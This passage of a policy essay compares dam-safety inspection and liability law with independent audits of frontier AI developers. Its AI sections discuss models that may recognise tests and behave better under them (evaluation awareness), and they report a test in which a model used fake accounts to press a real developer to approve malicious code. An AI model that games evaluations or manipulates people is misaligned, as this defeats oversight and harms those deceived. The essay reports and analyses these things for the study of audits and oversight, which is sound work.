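FERC's new version of Part 12D took effect in April 2022. It keeps the five-year interval but alternates two kinds of review. One is a periodic inspection, which is narrower than the old inspection and focuses on how the dam is performing. The other is a comprehensive assessment, in which engineers review the original drawings and calculations, compare the design with current practice, and analyse failure modes and risk. The risk analysis is semi-quantitative, meaning engineers place likelihoods and consequences in broad bands instead of calculating exact figures.

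FERC made several of the changes in direct response to Oroville. Consultants can no longer refer readers to a previous report for information that hasn't changed. If they agree with an old analysis, they must explain why, and if they can't find an old analysis, they must recommend a new one. FERC now approves the whole team, because one engineer seldom knows enough about geology, concrete, gates and floods to check everything.

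The rule also requires owners of high- and significant-hazard dams to run their own safety programme, with a named person in charge. FERC had started asking for these programmes after another dam it regulated, Taum Sauk in Missouri, failed in 2005. Its operators had pumped in too much water, and more than a billion gallons escaped.

The new procedure is clearly better on paper, but it is taking effect slowly. For dams already inspected under the old rules, the first comprehensive assessment may be due as late as the end of 2038, more than 21 years after the incident that prompted the change. Analyses of potential failure modes had been compulsory since 2003, and three of them did not prevent the trouble at Oroville. France and colleagues report that a 2005 analysis at Edenville turned up construction photographs showing that the builders hadn't compacted the embankment. Nobody then checked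 the section that later collapsed.

### The certificate at Brumadinho

At Oroville the engineers were wrong about the dam. At Brumadinho, in Brazil, engineers had serious doubts and their firm certified it anyway.

On 25 January 2019 a dam at an iron ore mine near the town of Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people, many of them mine workers in a canteen and offices directly below. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned it. Brazilian rules required an outside firm to declare the dam stable, and Vale chose and paid the firm. The Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, made that declaration in 2018.

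Engineers express stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress on it. At 1.0 the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength, while engineers commonly wanted at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the firm's engineers wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. After the collapse he told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether the firm was going to sign or not, and that he had taken this as pressure, with the firm's contract at stake.

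This evidence comes largely from a criminal investigation, and TÜV SÜD denies that it was legally responsible for the collapse. The low figure it calculated is harder to dismiss, because it appears in the firm's own work.

State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, 11 from Vale and 5 from TÜV SÜD. A dispute over jurisdiction then sent the case to the federal courts, where it began again in 2023. In March 2024 an appeals court halted the prosecution of Vale's former chief executive. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits and misleading investors, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle.

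Requiring the regulator to approve the inspector, as FERC does, would probably not have prevented this. TÜV SÜD was a well-known firm with qualified staff, so a regulator would have had little reason to reject it. A government engineer who read the calculations and compared 1.09 with 1.3 might have made a difference, and so might a rule that let the regulator, instead of Vale, choose the firm. Laws that require audits of AI developers must address the same conflict of interest.

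An honest certificate might not have saved everyone either. Experts hired by Vale's lawyers to study the collapse found that the dam had failed by static liquefaction, as Edenville did a year later, and that its many instruments had given no clear warning. The only safe course would have been to act on the calculation while the dam still looked sound, for example by moving the canteen and offices.

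### Whether inspection reduced failures

Premise 2 is that dam safety law made dams safer. A direct test would compare failure rates for similar dams with and without inspection. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and no study appears to separate the effect of inspection from everything else that changed.

The International Commission on Large Dams, a professional body, reported in 1995 that 2.2% of large dams built before 1951 had failed, against less than 0.5% of those built later. The newer dams had been standing for less time, but this explains only part of the gap, because about 70% of the failures happened within ten years of construction. Better design probably accounts for much of the improvement, since engineers learned a great deal about soil, floods and water pressure in the first half of the twentieth century. Approval of plans may have helped as well, by making builders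 use what engineers had learned. Periodic inspection of old dams can't have contributed much, because most of the difference appears in a dam's first decade.

Britain offers the most striking record. Its reservoirs have killed nobody by failing since the 1930 act came into force. Counting only Dale Dyke and Dolgarrog, there were two fatal disasters in the 62 years from 1864 to 1925, or about 0.032 a year. If that rate had continued for the next 95 years, the expected number would have been about 3, and the chance of having none would have been

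e^(−0.032 × 95) ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A period that begins and ends with a disaster exaggerates the rate. On the other hand, the count leaves out smaller fatal failures, such as one at Skelmorlie in Scotland that killed five people in 1925. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole record.

The record is weaker evidence for inspection than it first appears, because Britain enforced the law badly for more than half of that time. NS Energy notes that under the 1930 act many reservoirs went without regular inspections and owners did not carry out recommendations, which is why Parliament replaced it. The deaths had stopped despite this, but the law may still deserve some of the credit, because it also required qualified engineers to design new dams, and by then they had designed most of them.

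More recent British data include too few failures to show whether safety has changed. England had 2,142 registered large reservoirs at the end of 2024, according to the Environment Agency's *Biennial report on reservoir safety* (2025). The agency's *Post-incident reporting for reservoirs* (2024) covers eight incidents, only one of which was an actual failure, in 2018. Even a large improvement or decline in safety could therefore go unnoticed for decades.

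The United States has many more failures but counts them poorly. Published totals differ on whether 270 dams failed in ten years or in twenty. States also improved their reporting as they set up inspection programmes, so recorded failures could rise while the true number fell. Alabama, the last state without a dam safety law, is a poor comparison because calculating a failure rate requires a count of dams, and the state's count in 1975 was zero. Comparing dams regulated by FERC with those regulated by states would be no better, because they differ in size, age and how much money their owners have.

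Deaths are easier to count than dam failures, but they depend heavily on warning. Timely warnings kept the death toll low at Teton and at zero in Michigan in 2020, although dams failed in both places. Better forecasts, telephones and evacuation plans could therefore reduce deaths even if dams became no safer. Some of that reduction could still be due to dam law, which often requires evacuation plans.

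The best evidence for premise 2 is more indirect. Inspectors found thousands of dams with serious faults, and a larger spillway or a flatter slope makes failure less likely for reasons that don't depend on statistics. In California, the review of old dams after the 1971 earthquake led owners to alter or replace seven of them. In Wales, owners complete most of the safety work that engineers require. It would be very surprising if those repairs had prevented no failures, so premise 2 is probably true where inspection leads to repairs. But nobody can say how many failures inspection has prevented, or whether governments would have saved more lives by spending the money on warning sirens.

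FERC could learn part of the answer by randomizing the order of its first comprehensive assessments among dams of similar hazard. It has until 2038 to complete them, and some dams will have to wait years longer than others. FERC could then compare the serious faults that the new assessments find with those that ordinary inspections find over the same years.

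## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois has passed the first American law requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors, and California legislators have proposed a more intrusive one. "Audit" can mean several kinds of examination, and a developer can do well in one and badly in another.

| Examination | Question | Main evidence | Closest equivalent for a dam |
|---|---|---|---|
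| Compliance audit | Did the developer do what the law and its own policies require? | Records, interviews and internal controls | Checking that the owner had the dam inspected on time |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and how does it behave, in a given test? | The model's answers and actions | Reading the instruments, or calculating what the spillway can pass |
| Safety inspection | Could the model do serious harm, given its safeguards and its uses? | Records, test results and an analysis of how things could go wrong | FERC's comprehensive assessment |

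### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires only large frontier developers to have an auditor. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. From 2028 these developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they decide which capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards they then apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties and a few related ones, such as not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

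The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few such experts. These rules are looser than FERC's, because no official approves the auditor and the act doesn't bar someone who left the developer last month from auditing it.

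The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that testing the model is reasonably necessary, but that is hard to justify when the question is whether the developer followed its own procedures.

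The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The auditor doesn't have to certify that a model is safe or that the framework is adequate.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Officials who ask for the report are still entitled only to a version with redactions. (The act does exempt unredacted copies in officials' hands from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators may have expected some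 to get there.)

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, whereas FERC requires a dam owner to respond to recommendations from its consultant. A recorded deviation from the framework could still help the attorney general win a penalty, which gives the developer some reason to correct it.

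### How an unsafe model could pass

Suppose an imaginary company, Northgate, promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that can answer more than 20 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus. Under the framework, staff ask each question once, with web search off. Northgate's new model answers 12. Two managers sign the result, and the company publishes it and releases the model without the extra safeguards. But customers can turn on web search and let the model try repeatedly, and it would then answer 60.

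The auditor finds that Northgate set a threshold, ran the test, got the signatures and published the result. The auditor correctly reports that Northgate has substantially complied, but nobody asked the auditor whether the test resembled the way people use the model.

Now suppose a rival tests its model with every tool a customer could have and promises to repeat the tests every month, but runs one round three weeks late. If the auditor treats this as a material deviation, the more careful company gets the worse report. The penalty for breaking one's own framework also favors companies that promise less, because they have fewer commitments to break.

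Publication is a partial remedy, because outsiders can read Northgate's framework and object to its test, and Northgate must publish a justification if it weakens the framework. The auditor helps less, because the recommendations the act asks for are about ensuring compliance. The Edenville Dam also roughly met the standard in force when it failed, but Michigan's officials had at least written that standard, whereas in Illinois the developer writes it.

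A compliance audit can still catch a company that skipped tests it had promised in order to release before a competitor. This seems likely enough to happen to justify the audit.

### Other states and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much like the Illinois act, but summaries have disagreed about whether New York also requires an audit. Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* both state that neither California nor New York requires one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that advocates pushed for audits in both states, but that neither law included them. Those earlier proposals may explain some of the confusion about New York.

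Law firms also disagree about New York's thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that New York counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 casualties instead of 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois's thresholds closely track those in New York's amended act. The first account may rely on the act's text before it was amended. In Illinois, New York and California, only the attorney general can enforce the law. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

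California has since passed two laws on the auditors themselves, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law has yet led to an audit of any model, as de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The registry doesn't have to be fully operational until 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins in Illinois.

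On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced the Assure Act. It would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). State officials could also stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. Together, these provisions are closer to dam law than anything in Illinois, because the state would have both auditors' findings and the power to act on them.

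A second bill introduced that day would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving developers can use for AI that improves itself. It would also require independent verification of monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Both bills are early in the legislative process.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still a bill in Congress in late October 2026. By then, Anthropic had drafted its own version, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

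The Illinois act lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require an equivalent independent audit. This condition would offer no protection if a federal law overrode the act altogether.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some developers already let outsiders examine them. The best-documented case involves METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report runs to 186 pages and covers the threats of misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

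On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

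Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

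An engineer might similarly judge a doubtful dam safe for now because the reservoir is nearly empty. That judgement may be correct, but only until the water rises, and AI developers are trying to make their models more capable as fast as they can.

The withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion, which shows the value of letting outsiders read unredacted material. But the review was limited because the reviewers relied on evidence Anthropic had selected and written up, much as the consultants at Oroville relied on earlier reports.

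METR got much wider access for its next assessment, of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is more useful to a regulator than a finding that the company followed its procedures, because it concerns whether the company had measured its models correctly.

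The public can't check that conclusion properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so because the information could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern. METR at least kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A state engineer could read such evidence without publishing it, but the Illinois act doesn't guarantee that any official will see it.

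### Failure modes and standards

Dam engineers can draw on more than a century of failures when they list a dam's potential failure modes. They have missed some, including the one at Edenville, but investigators could find out afterwards what happened and add it to the list.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes specific pathways to harm, makes numbered claims about why each is unlikely, and lists limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. The format of a failure-mode analysis therefore carries over to AI quite well, but the evidence for each step is much weaker because nobody has a long record of similar models that caused a catastrophe, or of how they did it.

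Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concludes that talk of auditing is premature for one important risk, that of humans losing control of AI. Cotra, who works with METR, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' claims are also too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should for now investigate as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

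A dam inspector can compare a dam's factor of safety with an accepted minimum. At Brumadinho, any competent reader of the file could see that it was too low. Nobody has agreed on a minimum score that makes a frontier model acceptable. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those govern how to conduct an audit and don't specify how much risk is too much.

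Cotra's argument is strongest against certificates of safety and weaker against compliance audits, since an auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Investigation can also start before standards exist, and may help to produce them. American dam law developed roughly this way. County commissioners in Massachusetts inspected dams in the 1860s, long before engineers had a good theory of how soil behaves under water pressure. But those commissioners also approved the Mill River dam, so early inspections can give people unjustified confidence.

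### Models that change between inspections

FERC can leave five years between inspections because most dams change slowly, but a frontier model can be out of date within months. METR's October review concerned models from July, so its findings were about three months old when it was published. Annual audits would reach some models even later, and a developer could train, use and replace a model between two audits.

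The Illinois act partly allows for this. A developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. But the developer writes both, and the auditor looks at them afterwards.

Britain's supervising engineers, who watch reservoirs between formal inspections, are a better arrangement to copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar for AI in September 2026, when he asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had begun to receive this access, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They get desks, company computers and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team,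 and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a dam under inspection, some AI models can apparently tell when they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they otherwise would. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

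An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

or 5%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well, it also passes 95% of the time. The calculation becomes

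(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.20

so the inspectors know no more than they did before the test.

This difficulty has already led evaluators to disagree. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, and during the test the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because the models had detected that they were being evaluated. The results fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for safety.

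In other respects a model is easier to examine than a dam. Evaluators can run a model thousands of times under conditions as extreme as they like, whereas engineers can't fill a reservoir to the probable maximum flood to see what happens. Evaluators do have to contain the model properly, as the incident with the fake accounts showed. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs that it is being checked. The quality of a company's monitoring is therefore especially important, and METR thought Anthropic's was weaker than it looked.

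Part of premise 3 is that outside experts can find dangerous faults in a model or its developer's practices. They clearly can, since the institute's test exposed one and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's case for safety. But they can't yet treat a clean result as good evidence that a model is safe. A dam engineer who finds nothing wrong may also be mistaken, as at Oroville, but a model, unlike a dam, may behave differently when it is being tested.

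### Who is qualified and who is independent

FERC's consultants are licensed engineers. AI safety has no equivalent licence, so the lead auditor who signs the Illinois report has no professional qualification in the subject to lose. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. That is a short time to create a profession, since dam owners complain about a shortage of qualified consultants even after six decades of the federal requirement.

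People in a small profession also tend to know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those companies' staff also work. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

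Cotra's proposal addresses the point about social ties. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's unflattering October review gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker when the company can redact most of the best evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

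The Illinois act partly answers the objection about authority. From 2028 a large developer can't shut auditors out, and the auditor has a legal right to the relevant materials. But the developer can hire a different firm the following year. The act's ban on financial interests doesn't cover friendships or the hope of a job, although the auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest. An AI auditor with a few very large clients would face the same kind of commercial pressure as the firm that certified the dam at Brumadinho.

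The state could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so it has a way to collect the money. If officials don't know whom to choose, they could start with a list of approved people, as British ministers do for reservoir engineers, and California's registry could become such a list. Developers would object to giving their secrets to someone they hadn't picked, but the act's rules on confidentiality and reading documents on site would still protect them.

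## Owner liability for deaths and damage downstream

An inspector can tell an owner what is wrong with a dam, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the owner a financial reason to fix it. How strong that reason is depends on what victims must prove and whether a court can make the owner pay.

### A reservoir above a coal mine

In 1860 John Rylands had a reservoir built to supply his textile mill in Lancashire. The builders came across five old mine shafts filled with soil. When the reservoir filled, water burst through one of the shafts, ran through forgotten workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mine. Nobody died, but Fletcher had to abandon the mine.

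Claus, in *Oregon's Development of Absolute Liability Under the Rylands Doctrine*, explains why Fletcher lost at first. Trespass required a direct encroachment, and the water had crossed another property before reaching Fletcher's. The court did not think a pond was a nuisance. Negligence failed because Rylands himself had taken reasonable care. His engineer and contractor had not, but as Shugerman (2000) notes in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, an employer was not then responsible for independent contractors' carelessness.

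Fletcher won on appeal. Justice Blackburn ruled that a landowner who brings in and stores something that would probably cause harm if it got out "must keep it in at his peril". If it does get out, he must pay for the damage that naturally follows, however careful he was. Blackburn allowed an excuse if the victim was at fault, and perhaps if an act of God caused the escape. In 1868 the House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher*, but Lord Cairns confined it to what he called a "non-natural use" of land. A landowner is therefore liable if water he brought onto a hillside seeps into a neighbour's mine, but not if the water collected there naturally.

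The judges had worse floods than Fletcher's in mind. Burst reservoirs had killed many people in 1852 and, at Dale Dyke, in 1864. After the second disaster, Parliament appointed commissioners to assess claims against the water company, and the Lords insisted that victims should not have to prove negligence. Cairns, then a barrister, had advised on the compensation. Lord Bingham recounted this history in the House of Lords in *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003).

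In England, though, the family of someone who drowns can no longer recover damages for the death under the rule. Courts had awarded damages for personal injury under it in a few earlier cases, but the Lords later classified it as a form of nuisance, which protects interests in land. Lord Hoffmann concluded in the Transco case that the rule could not cover injuries to people (E-Law Resources' *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* quotes the passage). Lord Bingham doubted that anyone in the previous 60 years had won an English case on the rule alone, and Australia's highest court had already absorbed it into negligence in 1994. Bingham chose to keep it because he thought liability without fault was just in a small class of cases.

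American courts expanded the rule into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in general, which covers injuries and deaths as well as damage to land.

### Counting the American courts

Shugerman reviewed the state cases and found that most state courts that considered the Rylands rule accepted it well before the 1930s. He sorted the states by what their judges wrote between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s. For much of the twentieth century, legal historians had believed that American courts rejected the rule until about the 1930s or later.

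| Category | Shugerman's test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | A court cited the strict liability rule with approval, did not remark that other states disapproved, and did not later doubt it | 15 states and the District of Columbia |
| Leaning towards it | Courts made owners strictly liable for "artificial" or "non-natural" activities, or mostly approved of the rule | 9 states |
| Wavering | Courts went back and forth for much of the period | 5 states |
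| Rejecting | Courts explicitly rejected the rule, or declared that most states had | 3 states |

The first two groups make up three-quarters of the 32 states Shugerman could classify, but only half of the 48 states that existed by 1912. His criteria also measure what judges wrote about a rule, not whether dam owners had to pay. Many of the cases were about gas, oil, smoke or falling ice.

Binder (2002), in *Legal Liability for Dam Failures*, finds that a slight majority of states reject strict liability for dam failures, although the cases are few and mostly old. Binder and Shugerman read some of the same cases differently. Shugerman lists a 1919 Nebraska decision as adopting the Rylands rule, but Binder quotes it as holding that a dam's owner is "liable only for negligent construction or maintenance". Shugerman also cites a 1920 case against the Sweetwater Water Company as evidence that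 California stayed committed to the rule, while Binder cites it as a rejection.

Binder's reading of the Nebraska case is the more useful one for dams because it quotes what the court required of a dam's owner. ASDSO sensibly warns owners that the common law regards storing water as hazardous, but in many states victims would still have to prove negligence.

### Whether Johnstown changed the law

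Shugerman attributes the spread of strict liability mainly to dam failures, above all the Johnstown flood of May 1889. His best evidence comes from Pennsylvania. In 1886 the state's supreme court attacked the Rylands rule of strict liability and held that a family had to put up with mine water polluting their stream because coal was so important to the public. In 1891 the same court unanimously applied strict liability to coke ovens owned by the company of Andrew Carnegie, the most famous member of the club that owned the failed dam. Three of the judges had been in the 1886 majority, including the opinion's author, who came from near Johnstown.

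The timing suggests that the flood may have influenced the law elsewhere too. A month before the flood, Ohio's supreme court required proof of fault in a case about an exploding boiler. Less than two years after the flood, it adopted the Rylands rule in a case about flooding by a coal company. The *American Law Review*, probably the most influential legal periodical of its day, had recommended the rule two months after the flood, in a note about what it called a "rotten dam".

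Shugerman considers three other explanations:

- **The growth of cities.** Crowding put more people near dangerous industry. The first two states to adopt the rule, Massachusetts and Minnesota, used it for urban hazards such as collapsing chimneys and ice sliding off roofs. But New York and New Jersey were also urban, and they rejected the rule in the 1870s.
- **The economy.** Judges might have protected industry in hard times and made it pay in good ones. But New York and New Hampshire rejected the rule months before the financial panic of 1873, and states went on adopting it during the severe depression of the 1890s.
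- **Populist politics.** Hostility to big business was growing. But among the states that voted for the pro-business candidate, William McKinley, in 1896, 14 stuck with the rule and only 4 rejected it.

Shugerman rejects each of these as the main cause because none fits the whole pattern. The Johnstown explanation has the same problem. By his own dates, 5 of the 15 accepting states and at least 6 of the 9 leaning states took their positions before the dam failed. He attributes California's 1886 decision to local floods and dam failures, which is reasonable but doesn't explain Iowa, Illinois and several others. He thinks New Jersey was following other states rather than reacting to the disaster, and the same could be true of many more states.

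He also lists courts in 11 states outside Pennsylvania and Maryland that mentioned the flood, but a mention is weak evidence of influence. The Illinois case on his list was about a passenger's trunk that a railway had misrouted and the flood had swept away. According to Binder, the court considered the flood an act of God, which is nearly the opposite of blaming the dam's owners. A judge in Washington state wrote at length in 1912 about the lives lost to dams between Johnstown and Austin, but Washington rejected the Rylands rule. (Shugerman takes this to be Austin, Texas, where a dam failed in 1900. The judge was writing months after the disaster at Austin, Pennsylvania, which seems a likelier reference.)

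The Johnstown flood probably changed the minds of Pennsylvania's judges, and it may have hurried courts in nearby states. The evidence that it was the main cause of the change nationally is thin. A later article, *A Watershed Moment* (Shugerman 2008), makes the more modest claim that judges were "partly reacting in horror" to Johnstown and other modern dangers.

The change came too late for the people of Johnstown, who lost every suit against the club. HeinOnline's *The 1889 Johnstown Flood* attributes this to their failure to prove negligence. Shugerman thinks the greater difficulty was holding the club's rich members liable, since the club was a corporation. If he is right, strict liability would have won the survivors a judgment only against the club, which had lost its main asset in the flood. The negligence case looks strong, because an engineer warned the club in 1880 that its repairs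 leaked and that the dam needed a discharge pipe, and the club's president ignored him. But Claus, relying on a book from 1889, writes that the club hired a competent engineer who declared the dam sound.

### How a dam case runs today

Negligence is still the usual claim after a dam fails, and victims can bring it against the engineers and operators as well as the owner. Binder stresses that the care required rises with the danger. A farmer with a stock pond in empty country needs to take little care, but the owner of a large dam above a town must take so much that negligence comes close to strict liability in practice.

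Victims don't always have to prove why a dam failed. If it gives way without warning on a sunny day, courts may infer that somebody was careless, because well-kept dams don't normally fail that way. The owner must then produce evidence to the contrary. But if the dam fails in a flood, the owner can argue that the flood was an act of God, an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. An English judge said that owners must guard against the ordinary operation of nature but not against such events.

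Engineers' calculations have reduced the number of floods that count as acts of God. In a 1972 Colorado case, water flowed over a dam whose builders had made the spillway much smaller than the plans specified.

| | Cubic feet per second |
|---|---|
| Spillway as built | 4,500 |
| Largest flood previously known | 27,500 |
| Spillway as designed | 33,000 |
| Peak of the flood | 158,000 |
| Probable maximum flood | 200,000 |

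The court held that the flood was foreseeable, even though it was nearly six times as large as any on record, because it was smaller than the probable maximum flood. Binder concludes that the act of God defence will generally fail for any flood within that limit. The owners in this case would have had a weak defence under any test, because their spillway could not have passed even the largest flood on record. A harder case would be an owner who had built for that flood and then faced a larger one.

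An owner can also escape liability by showing that the flood would have destroyed the victim's house even if the dam had held. Engineers make the same comparison when they estimate how much harm a breach would add.

Breaking a safety regulation usually counts as negligence, but obeying one is not a complete defence. In the classic case, from 1932, two barges were lost in a storm while under tow by tugs that had no radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies used radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. In a 1980 case, a child was badly burned in pyjamas that met the federal flammability standard. The manufacturer knew the standard was inadequate, and the court upheld $1 million in punitive damages on top of $750,000 in compensation. So Michigan's rule that a dam like Edenville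 need pass only half the probable maximum flood would not necessarily protect an owner who knew the dam needed more capacity.

Inspectors can be liable too. A Kansas truck driver died in 1979 after hitting a hole in a turnpike bridge that consulting engineers had inspected within the previous year. The engineers argued that their contract required only a visual inspection. Two of them had apparently covered 345 bridges and the turnpike's other facilities in about five days. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld a $710,000 verdict against the engineers and the turnpike authority, and ruled that the engineers owed a duty to the travelling public as well as to their client.

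### Weighing a spillway against a flood

Hand described reasonable care as a balance between the likelihood of harm, its seriousness, and what it would cost to avoid. He later wrote this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

The imaginary dam used earlier to illustrate risk has a 1 in 200 chance of breaching each year, and a breach would kill ten people. Suppose that damages would come to $10 million for each death, plus $20 million for property, so that L is $120 million. A bigger spillway would cut the yearly chance of a breach to 1 in 100,000. The average loss it would prevent each year is

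(0.005 − 0.00001) × $120 million ≈ $600,000

If a spillway would prevent expected losses worth about $15.4 million today, calculated over 50 years at 3% interest, the owner is negligent not to build it for $6 million but can reasonably refuse if it costs $20 million.

The owner must still consider cheaper precautions. Suppose a siren and an evacuation plan would cost $50,000 a year and save eight of the ten people. They would prevent an average loss of 0.005 × $80 million, or $400,000 a year, so the owner would be negligent not to have them. Binder reaches the same conclusion about emergency plans without this calculation, even for states that don't require them.

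With the siren in place, a breach would cost only $40 million and the spillway would be worth about $5.1 million, so the owner could argue that even the $6 million spillway was too expensive.

Under strict liability, the owner who reasonably refused to build the $20 million spillway would still pay if the dam failed. This would give the owner no more reason to build it, because paying damages would be cheaper on average. But victims would receive compensation without a trial about spillway costs, and the owner would have to count future damages as a cost of keeping the lake. With the siren, those damages would average $200,000 a year, and some owners might drain the lake to avoid them.

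Real juries don't work this way, and Hand thought his factors were practically impossible to quantify. Jurors can also be hostile to a defendant who has tried to quantify them. Ford's managers had declined to add a $10 part that would have made the Pinto's fuel tank less likely to explode, and a California jury awarded $125 million, which was later cut to $3.5 million. If a dam owner wrote down the calculation above and then left the spillway unchanged, the victims' lawyer could use the calculation as strong evidence against the owner.

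### When the government owns the dam

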